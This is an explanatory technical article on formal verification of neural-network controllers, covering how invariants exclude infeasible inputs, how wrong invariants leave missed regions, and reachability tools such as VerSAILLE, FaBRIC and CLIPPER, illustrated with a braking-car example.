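# Leaving infeasible inputs out of the inspection of AI systems

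## What does it mean to call an input infeasible, and why leave it out of an inspection?

An infeasible input is one that an AI system would accept but that cannot occur in use. For example, a braking controller might read a car's speed from both the wheels and a satellite receiver. The software will accept 30 km/h from one and 200 km/h from the other, but no car travels at both speeds at once, so an engineer checking the controller may skip that combination. Many methods for inspecting AI systems rely on such exclusions to reduce the amount of behaviour that anyone has to examine. The exclusions are also risky, because a broken wheel sensor can report the wrong speed and produce the skipped combination on the road, where nobody has checked how the controller responds to it.

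An overseer (a regulator, a safety engineer, a developer's own test team) cannot check every input to an AI system. Most current systems are based on neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another through repeated weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Even a network that takes only grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10^1,888 possible inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, treat the number of inputs as effectively infinite and warn that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail in new situations.

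A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but finding one can take a great deal of computation. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, even for networks with a single layer and a single output. This means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from ReLU units, a common building block that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so n units allow up to 2^n patterns. The network is linear within each pattern, so a computer can check any one of them quickly, but there can be too many to check them all.

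Restricting the inputs can reduce the number of on/off patterns a proof must cover. If a unit stays on across the whole restricted region, the proof does not need a case in which it is off. Li and Li (2025) call such units stable in *MUC-G4*, and each one halves the worst-case number of patterns. A modest restriction can therefore save a lot of computation, though how much depends on the network.

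An inspection also needs a standard for judging outputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool, points out that nobody can write down the correct output for every input, since that is the task people built the network to do. Engineers can state what an aircraft controller should do when the other aircraft is far away and slow, but they have no standard for what it should do with physically absurd readings. Investigating a "failure" there would waste time.

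### The claim that an audit proves

The *input space* is the set of all inputs the system could accept in principle, whether or not they can occur. The *reachable set* contains only the inputs that can occur once the system is in use. Nobody knows exactly where this set ends, so the overseer relies on an *invariant*, a condition that she claims every input occurring in use satisfies. (The word also refers to the set of inputs that meet the condition.) She inspects all the inputs that satisfy the invariant and no others. Any inputs that can occur but that the invariant wrongly excludes form a *missed region*.

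Write I(x) for "input x satisfies the invariant", f(x) for the system's response and Q for "this response is acceptable". The audit then proves:

for every input x, if I(x), then Q(f(x)).

Li and Li give the equivalent form that automatic tools use. Such a tool searches for an input that satisfies I but whose response violates the required property Q. If no such input exists, the two conditions together are unsatisfiable and the claim holds. If one does exist, the tool can return it as a *counterexample*.

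The same formula appears in audits that exclude no inputs as infeasible. An engineer may prove "if the other aircraft is far away, the controller raises no alarm" and prove something else for aircraft close by. Here the if-part only marks where one rule applies, and other rules cover the remaining inputs. When the if-part contains an invariant, no rule covers the inputs that violate it. The mathematics is the same in both uses, so a reader of a proof has to find out which one the engineer intended.

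The audit claim guarantees good behaviour in use exactly when the invariant I contains the reachable set. If it does, every input that occurs is reachable and so satisfies I, and the audit claim then implies that the response is acceptable. If even one reachable input lies outside I, the audit claim puts no condition on the response to that input, and a system that behaves disastrously there passes the same audit with the same proof. The actual system may behave well on that input, but the audit is not evidence that it does.

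*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the general principle for systems that combine software with physical machinery: a guarantee about a model yields a guarantee about the world when a true assumption links the two. Without that assumption, the guarantee covers only the model. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) says that guarantees for neural-network controllers are void when circumstances don't match the assumptions, and that engineers can hardly re-derive the guarantees while the system is running.

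Since nobody knows the exact reachable set, the invariant is nearly always an approximation, and the direction of the error matters more than its size. An *over-approximation* contains the whole reachable set and perhaps more. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* illustrates this with a drawing in which curves stand for all possible runs of a program and a red area stands for the forbidden states. The analyst replaces the curves, which no computer can list in full, with a simpler band that covers all of them. If the band avoids the red area, every curve does too. If the band touches the red area, the analyst gets an alarm, which may be false because the overlap may contain no real run.

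An *under-approximation* may omit part of the reachable set. Testing works this way, as Cousot notes, because it examines only some of the possible runs and misses errors in the others. This is acceptable in testing, where readers know that only a sample was checked, but it does more harm in a proof whose reader assumes the invariant covers everything. An invariant that is too wide produces a counterexample that someone can examine and dismiss, whereas one that is too narrow produces no output that would reveal the mistake.

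An invariant that once contained the reachable set can also stop containing it if the set grows and the invariant isn't updated. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a verifier's guarantee as exact within its declared domain, but needing new validation when that domain changes, for instance when new obstacles or new kinds of task appear.

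### An example with 10,000 cells

Suppose an overseer divides the input space into 10,000 cells of equal size that each take the same effort to inspect. Her invariant admits 7,000 of them. 6,000 cells are actually reachable, and 100 of these lie outside the invariant.

| | Inside the invariant (inspected) | Outside the invariant (skipped) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 5,900 | 100 | 6,000 |
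| Unreachable | 1,100 | 2,900 | 4,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The invariant excludes 3,000 cells, which cuts inspection by 30 per cent. It is right about 2,900 of them, but the other 100 do occur, so it is not an over-approximation of the feasible cells. Nor is it a sample of them, because it admits 1,100 cells that never occur. Leaving out the 100 feasible cells saves very little inspection. If the overseer had widened the invariant to include them, she would have inspected 7,100 cells and still saved 29 per cent.

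The auditor knows only the bottom row of the table. If all 7,000 cells pass, she can correctly report that the system behaves acceptably on every input that satisfies the invariant, but her report would be the same if the missed region were empty. A second, slower and more careful audit of the same 7,000 cells would still miss the same 100 cells.

A small software example shows this effect. SPARK is a programming language for high-reliability software, and GNATprove is a tool that proves properties of SPARK programs. AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, a page of the SPARK documentation, includes a program that receives a whole number X. The programmer tells the tool to assume that X is greater than zero, then to prove the same thing on the next line. GNATprove prints "assertion proved" and doesn't mention zero or negative numbers, because the programmer has declared them impossible, even though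 X can still be zero. If the programmer changes one word to turn the assumption into an ordinary assertion, which the tool must check, GNATprove warns that it might fail and gives X = 0 as a counterexample.

### How much harm a wrong invariant allows

A short calculation shows how much depends on the invariant. Let x be the chance that an input arriving in use falls outside the invariant, and let y be the chance of harm when the input falls inside. Harm can come about in either place, so

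P(harm) = x · P(harm, given outside) + (1 − x) · y.

Nobody has inspected the behaviour outside, so the only safe figure for the chance of harm there is 1. This gives

P(harm) ≤ x + (1 − x)y ≤ x + y.

The chance of harm is at most the chance of leaving the invariant plus the chance of harm within it, whether or not the two are independent.

Suppose that each of the 6,000 reachable cells in the example comes up equally often. Then x is 100/6,000, or about 1.7 per cent. Even if a flawless proof brings y down to zero, the bound stays at 1.7 per cent per use. If the 100 missed cells come up only once in a million uses, the bound falls to one in a million with the same table and the same audit. So the number of missed cells matters less than how often the system lands in one.

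The bound is pessimistic wherever the uninspected behaviour is harmless, but it comes close to the true figure if breaking the assumption rarely ends safely. Ruchkin and colleagues look for assumptions of this kind. They want at most a small fraction of the runs of their model that break the assumption to end safely.

In practice an overseer seldom knows x as a frequency and has only a degree of belief that the invariant is right. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the same expression for that situation. An expert believes, with doubt x, that a system's probability of failure on each demand is no more than y. In the worst case, the system fails at rate y if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then x + y − xy, so the expert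 cannot claim a failure rate lower than x. To claim a rate of one in 1,000 from a belief that the rate is at most one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91 per cent confidence in that belief. Few people could defend that much confidence in an invariant taken from engineering judgement.

Experience in use quickly reduces the lowest failure probability an expert can claim, because a system that often leaves its invariant and always fails when it does will soon fail in use. Bishop and colleagues start from 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. Before any trial, the expert can claim only 0.010495; after 50 demands without failure, the figure falls to 0.000573. This result requires that demands are drawn as they would arise in real operation and that every outcome is judged correctly. Test inputs generated from the invariant do not qualify, since they never enter the region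 it missed.

Doubts also add up when an audit relies on several invariants. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, state that the doubt in the conclusion of a safety argument is at most the sum of the doubts in its parts, even when these are correlated. Five invariants with one per cent doubt each therefore leave up to five per cent doubt in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum for general use, because in a large argument it makes confidence in the conclusion very low whatever the argument's structure. The sum is still a valid upper bound on an overseer's doubt.

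### Four grounds for calling an input infeasible

How large x is depends on why anyone thought the input impossible. *Physical law* is the firmest reason. A car cannot travel at two speeds at once, whatever fault its software has. But physical laws constrain the world, and an AI system receives only measurements of it, which can be wrong because of noise, delay or broken sensors. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on guarantees for computer-controlled machinery and extracted 423 assumptions, which they labelled by type. Only 8.5 per cent of the labels were for sensing and perception, against 53.8 per cent for properties of the mathematical model. They conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

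Other inputs are excluded because *the system's own dynamics* prevent them. A lift controller that always closes the doors before it starts the motor never has to deal with open doors at full speed, because no sequence of its steps leads to that state. This reasoning holds only as far as the machine matches its design. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that engineers regard "unreachable" code, such as disabled debugging routines, as a hazard, since experience shows that a fault may make it reachable.

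*Format rules* exclude inputs that break the conventions of the data, such as a thirteenth month or a total that differs from the sum of its items. People make these rules, and a sender can ignore them. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, part of a development process for SPARK software, notes that the proof tool assumes certain values read from outside the program are valid. The user is responsible for ensuring that they are, and an invalid value invalidates the proofs that depend on it. Rules of conduct can also be broken. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for AI agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot that can drive through a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. The policy makes the robot's presence there at those hours illegitimate,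 but the robot could still be there.

The weakest ground for calling an input infeasible is *patterns in past data*, meaning that nobody has seen such an input before. Engineers have long specified by hand a system's *operating range*, the conditions under which they check it and declare it fit for use. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the range solely from recorded data. The result may well describe normal use more accurately than an expert's guess, but it cannot show that future inputs will stay within the range. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 representative trials without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to a pattern that holds across 4,602 recorded inputs, so a system that handles a million inputs a day could still meet nearly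 a thousand exceptions daily.

### Assumed, proved or enforced

An invariant has a standing as well as a ground. Its standing depends on what anyone has done to make sure it holds. An *assumed* invariant rests only on the judgement of the person who wrote it down. Conditions on the outside world often have to be assumed at the time of the audit. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) observes that engineers cannot discharge an assumption about the environment until they know which environment the software will run in.

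A *proved* invariant follows from a description of the system. The usual proof, which AdaCore explains for program loops, has two parts. It shows that the condition holds at the start, and that if the condition holds before a step, it also holds after it. A condition that meets both requirements is called an *inductive invariant*, and it always holds in the system as described. Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a formal certificate establishes properties only under its stated assumptions. Proving an invariant therefore means trusting the model of the system instead of the invariant itself, and that trust may or may not be more justified.

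An *enforced* invariant has a mechanism behind it that acts while the system runs, such as a filter that rejects any input outside the line. Enforcement shrinks the set of inputs that can reach the audited component until the invariant contains that set, rather than widening the invariant. Even a pattern in past data, which is a weak ground by itself, becomes sound for that component once a reliable filter rejects everything that breaks the pattern. The 100 live cells of the example remain, but they now lead to a refusal, a shutdown or a backup controller, and somebody has to inspect that response instead.

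An assumption written into a program may or may not be checked when the program runs, depending on how the program was compiled. *Pragma Assume*, a page in the manual for the GCC family of compilers, gives the example of a program that depends on a certain type of number occupying at least 64 bits. Nobody can prove this from the program alone, but the line of code that states it can serve as a check when the program runs. According to AdaCore, the compiler ignores such checks by default, and an engineer has to switch them on. The proof tool GNATprove produces the same report whether they are on or off.

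## How can one work out which states a system can reach?

The inputs that a controller receives depend on its own earlier outputs. For example, a network that brakes a car early will encounter short gaps at high speed far less often than one that brakes late. To find the set of reachable states, an overseer therefore has to follow the network and the machine it controls together over time, which engineers call a *closed-loop check*. An *open-loop check* covers only the network's individual responses, and *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing controller, notes that this alone cannot establish that the whole system stays safe.

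An overseer can calculate forwards from the system's starting states, or backwards from the accidents she wants to rule out. She can also look for an inductive invariant. Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at speed v, with a gap d between them. The car ahead holds its speed, and the following car can brake at up to B = 8 m/s². At full braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) = v²/16 metres before the car stops closing, which is 25 metres when v is 20 m/s. Every half-second, a controller reads v and d and sets the braking for the next half-second. The pair (v, d) is the *state* of the system and also the controller's input.

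### Forwards from the starting states

Forward reachability starts with the set of possible starting states, R₀, and repeatedly calculates which states the system can reach in one more step. If Φ stands for one complete step of controller and physics, then R₁ = Φ(R₀), R₂ = Φ(R₁), and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the overseer has calculated.

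Suppose a car's controller brakes at 8 m/s² when the closing speed is above 20 m/s and at 6 m/s² otherwise. The car starts with a closing speed of 19 to 21 m/s and a gap of 29 to 31 metres, and the overseer wants to know whether it always keeps enough room to stop. The simplest calculation tracks a separate range for each quantity. Braking lies between 6 and 8 m/s², so half a second later the speed lies between 15 and 18 m/s and the gap between 19.25 and 22.5 metres. A car at 18 m/s needs 20.25 metres to stop, which is more than the smallest gap in that range, so the calculation raises an alarm.

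The alarm is false. To arrive at 18 m/s, the car would have to start at 21 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², but this controller brakes at 8 m/s² from that speed. The calculation missed this because it treated speed and braking as separate ranges. If the overseer splits the starting box at 20 m/s and repeats the calculation for each half, both end with speeds between 16 and 17 m/s and gaps of at least 19.5 metres. A car at 17 m/s needs only 18.1 metres, so the alarm disappears.

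The second step correctly raises an alarm. A car that starts at 21 m/s with a gap of 29 metres slows to 17 m/s with 19.5 metres left. The controller then reduces braking to 6 m/s², and half a second later the car is at 14 m/s with 11.75 metres left, but it needs 12.25. It hits the car ahead about 2.1 seconds after the start. A single-step forward analysis would have passed this controller.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates such calculations for real networks. The tool bounds each building block of the network and of the physics from below and above with linear functions, combines these into bounds on the next state, and repeats this for each later step. When a bound is too loose to settle a question, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. A graphics processor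 can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

The bounds are over-approximations because a computer usually cannot store the exact set. It can store boxes, or the more flexible shapes produced by applying a polynomial to a box. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that no such shape exactly matches even the graph of one sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped unit common in neural networks. Their method replaces each sigmoid with a polynomial and enlarges the enclosing set to cover the largest possible error. If the enclosing set at one step contains every reachable state, so does the set at the next step, and no reachable state is lost. The method returns PROVEN if the enclosing sets satisfy the requirement and UNKNOWN otherwise, because an apparent violation may involve only states the system cannot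 reach.

The width of the enclosures depends heavily on the approximation. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near one point but can be useless further away. Xie and Alanwar enclose the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

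The errors also build up, because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, including states that the system cannot reach. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. *Lagrangian Reachabililty* (2017) illustrates it with a tilted ellipse of states. A box aligned with the ellipse's own axes fits it fairly well, but a box aligned with the coordinate axes includes much more empty space. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains that these errors can compound significantly in a closed loop, and recommends cutting the set into pieces, as in the braking example. The union of the pieces' enclosures still contains every reachable state and is often much smaller than one enclosure for the whole set.

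According to *Higher Order Methods for Differential Inclusions* (2012), the computation needed for cutting grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten slices per variable produce 100 pieces for the braking car, which has two variables, and a trillion for an aircraft model with twelve.

### Backwards from the accident

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds the states that lead to them. Suppose the two cars touch at some closing speed w above zero, even though the driver braked fully. Running the motion in reverse shows that the closing speed v and gap d at any earlier moment of the braking satisfied v² = w² + 16d, so d was less than v²/16. Conversely, full braking from any state with d below v²/16 ends in a collision. These are exactly the states from which no controller can prevent a collision.

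A given controller may lead to a collision from many more states than these. The controller in the forward example brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, so it needs a gap of 33.3 metres, while full braking needs 25 metres. Backward analysis of a particular network has to find all the states from which that network leads to a collision.

Disturbances can change whether a state leads to an accident. Suppose the car ahead may slow down by up to 1 m/s². From 20 m/s with a gap of 26 metres, full braking prevents a collision if the car ahead holds its speed, but not if it slows throughout, because the following car then needs 28.6 metres. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that *may* lead to a target from states that *must* lead there whatever the disturbance. An overseer who wants to rule out an accident needs all the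 states that may lead to it, so she can safely use an over-approximation. If she wants to show that the system reaches a goal, she needs states that must lead there, and an under-approximation is the safe choice because an over-approximation could include states that miss the goal.

Backward calculation is usually harder than forward calculation because a network does not run in reverse. When a ReLU unit outputs zero, its input could have been any negative number. Akinwande and colleagues use an optimisation program to search the operating range for states whose next state could lie in the target, and to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable among them. These limits form a box, which is larger than necessary at first because the operating range is wide. The algorithm then searches again within that box. In their experiments, it stops once a round shrinks the box by less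 than about one per cent, or after ten rounds.

### A condition that every step preserves

Forward and backward calculations of this kind cover a fixed number of steps. That is enough for a single braking manoeuvre, but a cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. An inductive invariant holds for any length of time.

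The backward calculation has already supplied a candidate for the braking car: d ≥ v²/16. If the operating range covers gaps up to 200 metres and closing speeds up to 50 m/s, the state space is a rectangle with an area of 200 × 50 = 10,000. The area that the invariant excludes is

∫₀⁵⁰ v²/16 dv = 50³/48 ≈ 2,604,

or about 26 per cent of the state space. An overseer may leave out this part only if the controller really does preserve the condition.

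At v = 20 m/s and d = 30 metres, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it satisfies the invariant. Over a step of half a second, a constant braking rate b changes the speed to v − 0.5b and the gap to d − 0.5v + 0.125b.

| Action | New speed (m/s) | New gap (m) | Gap needed (m) | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 20 | 20 | 25 | Broken |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 18 | 20.5 | 20.25 | Kept |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 16 | 21 | 16 | Kept |

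At full braking, the car has 5 metres to spare both before and after the step, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. The difference between them stays constant until the car stops closing the gap, so full braking preserves the invariant from every state that satisfies it. Weaker braking uses up some of the margin, and from this state the controller must brake at about 3.8 m/s² or more.

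The argument is not circular, even though the overseer assumes the invariant in order to prove it, because the assumption and the conclusion concern different moments. The overseer shows that if the invariant holds at one reading, it holds at the next. An invariant that holds at the start therefore holds at every later reading, as in any proof by induction. A circular argument would support any condition, but this test can reject a bad one. For instance, it rejects "the gap is at least 10 metres", because that condition is true at 20 m/s with a gap of 12 metres, but half a second of full braking reduces the gap to 3 metres.

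The induction also requires the starting state to satisfy the invariant. If a third car cuts in 15 metres ahead while the closing speed is 20 m/s, the new starting state does not satisfy it, so the proof does not apply to anything that follows.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call a set *control invariant* if some choice of control can always keep the state inside it. The set d ≥ v²/16 is control invariant because full braking is always available, but a particular network may not brake hard enough to keep the state inside it.

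Elementary physics gives the invariant for the braking car, but for most machines engineers have to search for one. A common approach is to train a second neural network as a *barrier function*, whose value is zero or more inside the invariant set and negative outside it. In the braking example, d − v²/16 is such a function. Engineers then have to prove that the trained function marks out an invariant set. According to Vertovec and colleagues, this proof is the main computational bottleneck, and the computation it requires depends on the size of the network and the number of state variables. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) describes constructing control-invariant sets for systems with neural-network components as still an open problem, and proposes testing a finite number of representative control actions instead of infinitely many.

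### From a safe set to a safe network

Teuber and colleagues connect a proved invariant to a particular neural network. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. In their cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking, but it permits holding speed only if 2B(d − vT) > v², where T is the longest time between two decisions. At v = 20, d = 30 and T = 0.5 in the example above, the left side is 320 and the right side is 400, so the envelope forbids holding speed, which agrees with the table.

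An engineer first proves that any controller that obeys the envelope preserves the invariant and never causes a collision. She does this in differential dynamic logic, a formal language that covers both a controller's decisions and the continuous motion between them. An existing method, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula for testing single actions. Write I(x) for "state x satisfies the invariant" and g(x) for the network's output in that state. The VerSAILLE theorem states:

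if no state x satisfies I(x) while the envelope forbids g(x) in x, then the system with the network in control is safe for unlimited time.

The proof is by induction over control steps. The system starts inside the invariant. If it is inside at some step, the envelope permits the network's action, so a controller that obeys the envelope could have taken the same step. The engineer has already proved that all such steps are safe and end inside the invariant, so the system is also inside at the next step.

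The theorem has the same form as the audit claim in the previous section, with "the envelope permits this action" as the standard for an acceptable response. It also justifies leaving out the remaining states. A network might accelerate while travelling at 40 m/s with a gap of 10 metres and still pass, since a car that starts inside the invariant never gets into that state. The network check is open-loop, so it takes much less computation than following the network and the physics together. After retraining the network, engineers repeat only this check, because the proof about the physics does not involve the network.

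For their cruise-control experiment, Teuber and colleagues used gaps up to 100, relative speeds between −200 and 200 and a maximum braking rate of 100, without stating units. The invariant excludes about 53 per cent of that range. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and the braking condition contains a square, so the researchers also wrote an algorithm called Mosaic that lets these verifiers handle it. Their tool took 47 to 300 seconds per network.

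The tool found that a network with four layers of 64 units chose forbidden actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They propose an emergency-braking backup for that small region. The unlimited guarantee depends on this backup, because the induction requires a permitted action in every state inside the invariant.

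They also tried four existing closed-loop tools on 0.009 per cent of the state space. One of them, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no conclusion. VerSAILLE took 124 seconds to prove safety for the whole space over unlimited time. The comparison leaves out the work of finding and proving the envelope, which an engineer has to do once for each kind of system.

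A further experiment with NNV shows that an approximation that leaves out part of the invariant can make an unsafe network pass verification. Teuber and colleagues wanted NNV to prove that no run leaves the invariant. The tool cannot represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they gave it a smaller region that stopped short of the edge. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" part of the range for the original network, which had caused crashes. The smaller region had left out the states near the edge, where unsafe behaviour was most likely.

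In another case study, a network learned to steer an airship in changing wind. It did very well on average, and the problem was discovered only when verification proved the network unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could defeat it.

VerSAILLE has limits of its own. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified, taken from aircraft collision avoidance, had 270 ReLU units. The method also lets engineers restrict the proof to the range of values on which they trained the network, by adding a test to the model that discards any run that leaves the range. The theorem then covers only runs that stay inside the range, and engineers have to assume that the actual car stays inside it.

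### Two algorithms from 2026

Many systems have no known invariant, so researchers have also tried to make step-by-step calculation faster. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues published one such strategy, FaBRIC, in March 2026. To show that a system avoids an accident within a given number of steps, FaBRIC calculates forwards for the first steps and backwards from the accident for the rest. If the forward sets contain no unsafe state, and the last of them shares no state with the backward sets, no run can lead to the accident within those steps. To show that the system reaches a goal, FaBRIC checks that the last forward set lies entirely inside the set of states that must lead there.

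Backward steps take more computing time than forward steps, so the researchers give at least three-quarters of the steps to the forward part. FaBRIC saves time by stopping the forward calculation before its sets have grown to their widest. The researchers tested it on a cart with a rotating actuator (TORA), a simplified car and the attitude control of a rigid aircraft, each with networks of three sizes. The table gives the times for the largest networks. FaBRIC needs separate runs for the goal and for the accident, whereas one forward analysis covers both, so its column adds the two runs.

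| System | State variables | Steps | Forward only (s) | FaBRIC, both runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 10 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

For the car, each run alone was more than seven times as fast as the forward analysis, but a fair comparison counts both runs, which together were 3.7 times as fast. On the easy cart problem, the backward analysis took more time than it saved. On attitude control, the run that rules out the accident was 1.7 times as fast as the forward analysis, but the run for the goal was slower, and the two together took about twice as long as the forward analysis. FaBRIC therefore helps most when a forward analysis has to cover many steps, and an overseer who only needs to rule out an accident gains more from it.

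The backward sets improved more consistently. For attitude control, the new algorithm's enclosures had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of those from HyBReach-MILP, the previous best tool, and took less time to compute. For the simplified car, they were about 40 times smaller. However, no system in these tests had more than six state variables, and Akinwande and colleagues report that the under-approximations needed for goals remain sensitive to the number of variables.

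*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduces CLIPPER, which concentrates on the forward direction. CLIPPER joins all the time steps into one large calculation, with a copy of the network and the physics for each step. Its quick mode reduces the result to a box after every step and so loses the links between variables, as the simple calculation for the braking car did. A slower mode preserves many of those links by bounding later states with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances.

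When a bound is too loose, CLIPPER cuts the problem into parts. It can cut the range of a state variable at any time step or split a unit of the network into its on and off cases. It uses a score to estimate which cut would tighten the bound most. In a test with 96 pieces on two of the systems, allowing cuts in the middle of the run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cuts at the start alone, although the calculation took somewhat longer.

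Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verification tools. It solved 10 of them, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. The requirement holds in eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. The requirement is false in the other four, which count as solved because CLIPPER calculated the reachable sets. On a simplified car similar to the one above, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older tools that use the same general approach took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA took only 13 seconds, probably because it can store tilted shapes, which fit better than boxes when the set of states rotates.

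CLIPPER failed on a quadrotor with twelve state variables over 50 steps and on a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables over 40 steps, but it calculated the reachable sets of an aircraft model with twelve variables over 20 steps in under 15 seconds. The number of variables alone therefore does not determine whether a problem can be solved.

In these tests, CLIPPER never split a network unit, because most of the error came from the physics. Only seven of the 500 units in the simplified car's controller could be either on or off in the reachable region during the first pass. The other 493 were stable in the sense of the previous section, so at most 2⁷ = 128 on/off patterns were possible at any one step, compared with the 2⁵⁰⁰ that the full input space might allow. However, the starting set is very small, and a wider one could leave fewer units stable.

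Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to an emergency-braking system with a camera. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but a short argument about stopping distance is enough to settle 1,105 of them. The brakes cannot push the car forward, and drag slows it even when the network does not brake. If the gap is longer than the distance the car can travel without braking, the cell is safe whatever the network does. Analysis of the network added only 11 cells, and 2,752 stayed open. The image-based experiments took 120 hours in total on a graphics processor, while the stopping-distance test takes microseconds per cell.

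Both algorithms prove their results about a model that advances in discrete time steps. In its benchmarks, CLIPPER updates the position as if the speed were constant within each step. For the braking car at 20 m/s, this gives a gap of 20 metres after half a second of full braking, while the exact gap is 21 metres. Underestimating the gap is safe, but the same rule would overestimate it if the car were speeding up. Xie and Alanwar explain how to extend such proofs to continuous motion by adding an error bound for each step and another for the time between steps.

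Neither algorithm works out the conditions of use. FaBRIC's user supplies the operating range, the starting states and the largest disturbances. Its backward search looks only inside the operating range, so if the range is too narrow, the search can miss states that lead to an accident without the user noticing. A range is easy to get wrong. For example, the published description of the simplified car gives the operating range for speed as −1 to 1, but the car starts at about 1.5. This may be a misprint that never affected the computation.

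CLIPPER's user likewise supplies the starting states, the disturbances and the range of states to certify. In the competition problems, the disturbances that Akinwande and colleagues state are all zero except one, which is at most 0.0001 and applies to the simplified car's speed. A proof under those conditions does not cover a gust of wind or an uneven road.

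## How do satisfiability checks discard impossible combinations of conditions?

The VerSAILLE theorem turns the safety of a controller into the question of whether any single state satisfies the invariant while the network responds to it with a forbidden action. Engineers answer such questions with a *solver*, a program that either finds values that meet a list of conditions or proves that none exist. For the braking car, the conditions are that the gap d is at least v²/16, the braking rate is the network's output for v and d, and half a second later the gap is shorter than the car needs to stop. If the network keeps the car at 20 m/s when the gap is 30 metres, the solver can return that state as a counterexample.

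The list of conditions describes a failure, so the engineer hopes it is unsatisfiable. The labels are easy to misread. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), an overview of an annual contest between verification tools, SAT means the property does not hold and UNSAT means it does.

A solver can't try every state, so it finds small groups of conditions that contradict each other. Any longer list that contains such a group is also impossible, so the solver can discard it without checking it separately.

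### A contradiction between two units

Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, give a very small example. A network has a single input x and two ReLU units, one with weight w and the other with weight −w. Each unit is on when its weighted input is above zero. If w is positive, the four on/off patterns need these inputs:

| Unit with weight w | Unit with weight −w | Inputs that produce the pattern |
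|---|---|---|
| On | On | None |
| On | Off | x above 0 |
| Off | On | x below 0 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 |

Both units cannot be on together, since x would have to be positive and negative at once. Suppose the network has 17 more units in later layers. A quarter of its 2¹⁹ = 524,288 patterns have both units on. A solver that detects the contradiction at the start can drop all 131,072 of them after one check.

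Software engineers already use this method on ordinary programs. A program might test whether a customer is over 65 and later test whether the same customer is under 18. Both tests can't be true in the same run, so the path through both "yes" branches is infeasible. *Symbolic execution* finds such paths by running the program with letters in place of numbers and collecting the condition at each branch. When the conditions collected so far contradict each other, the analysis abandons that path and every continuation of it.

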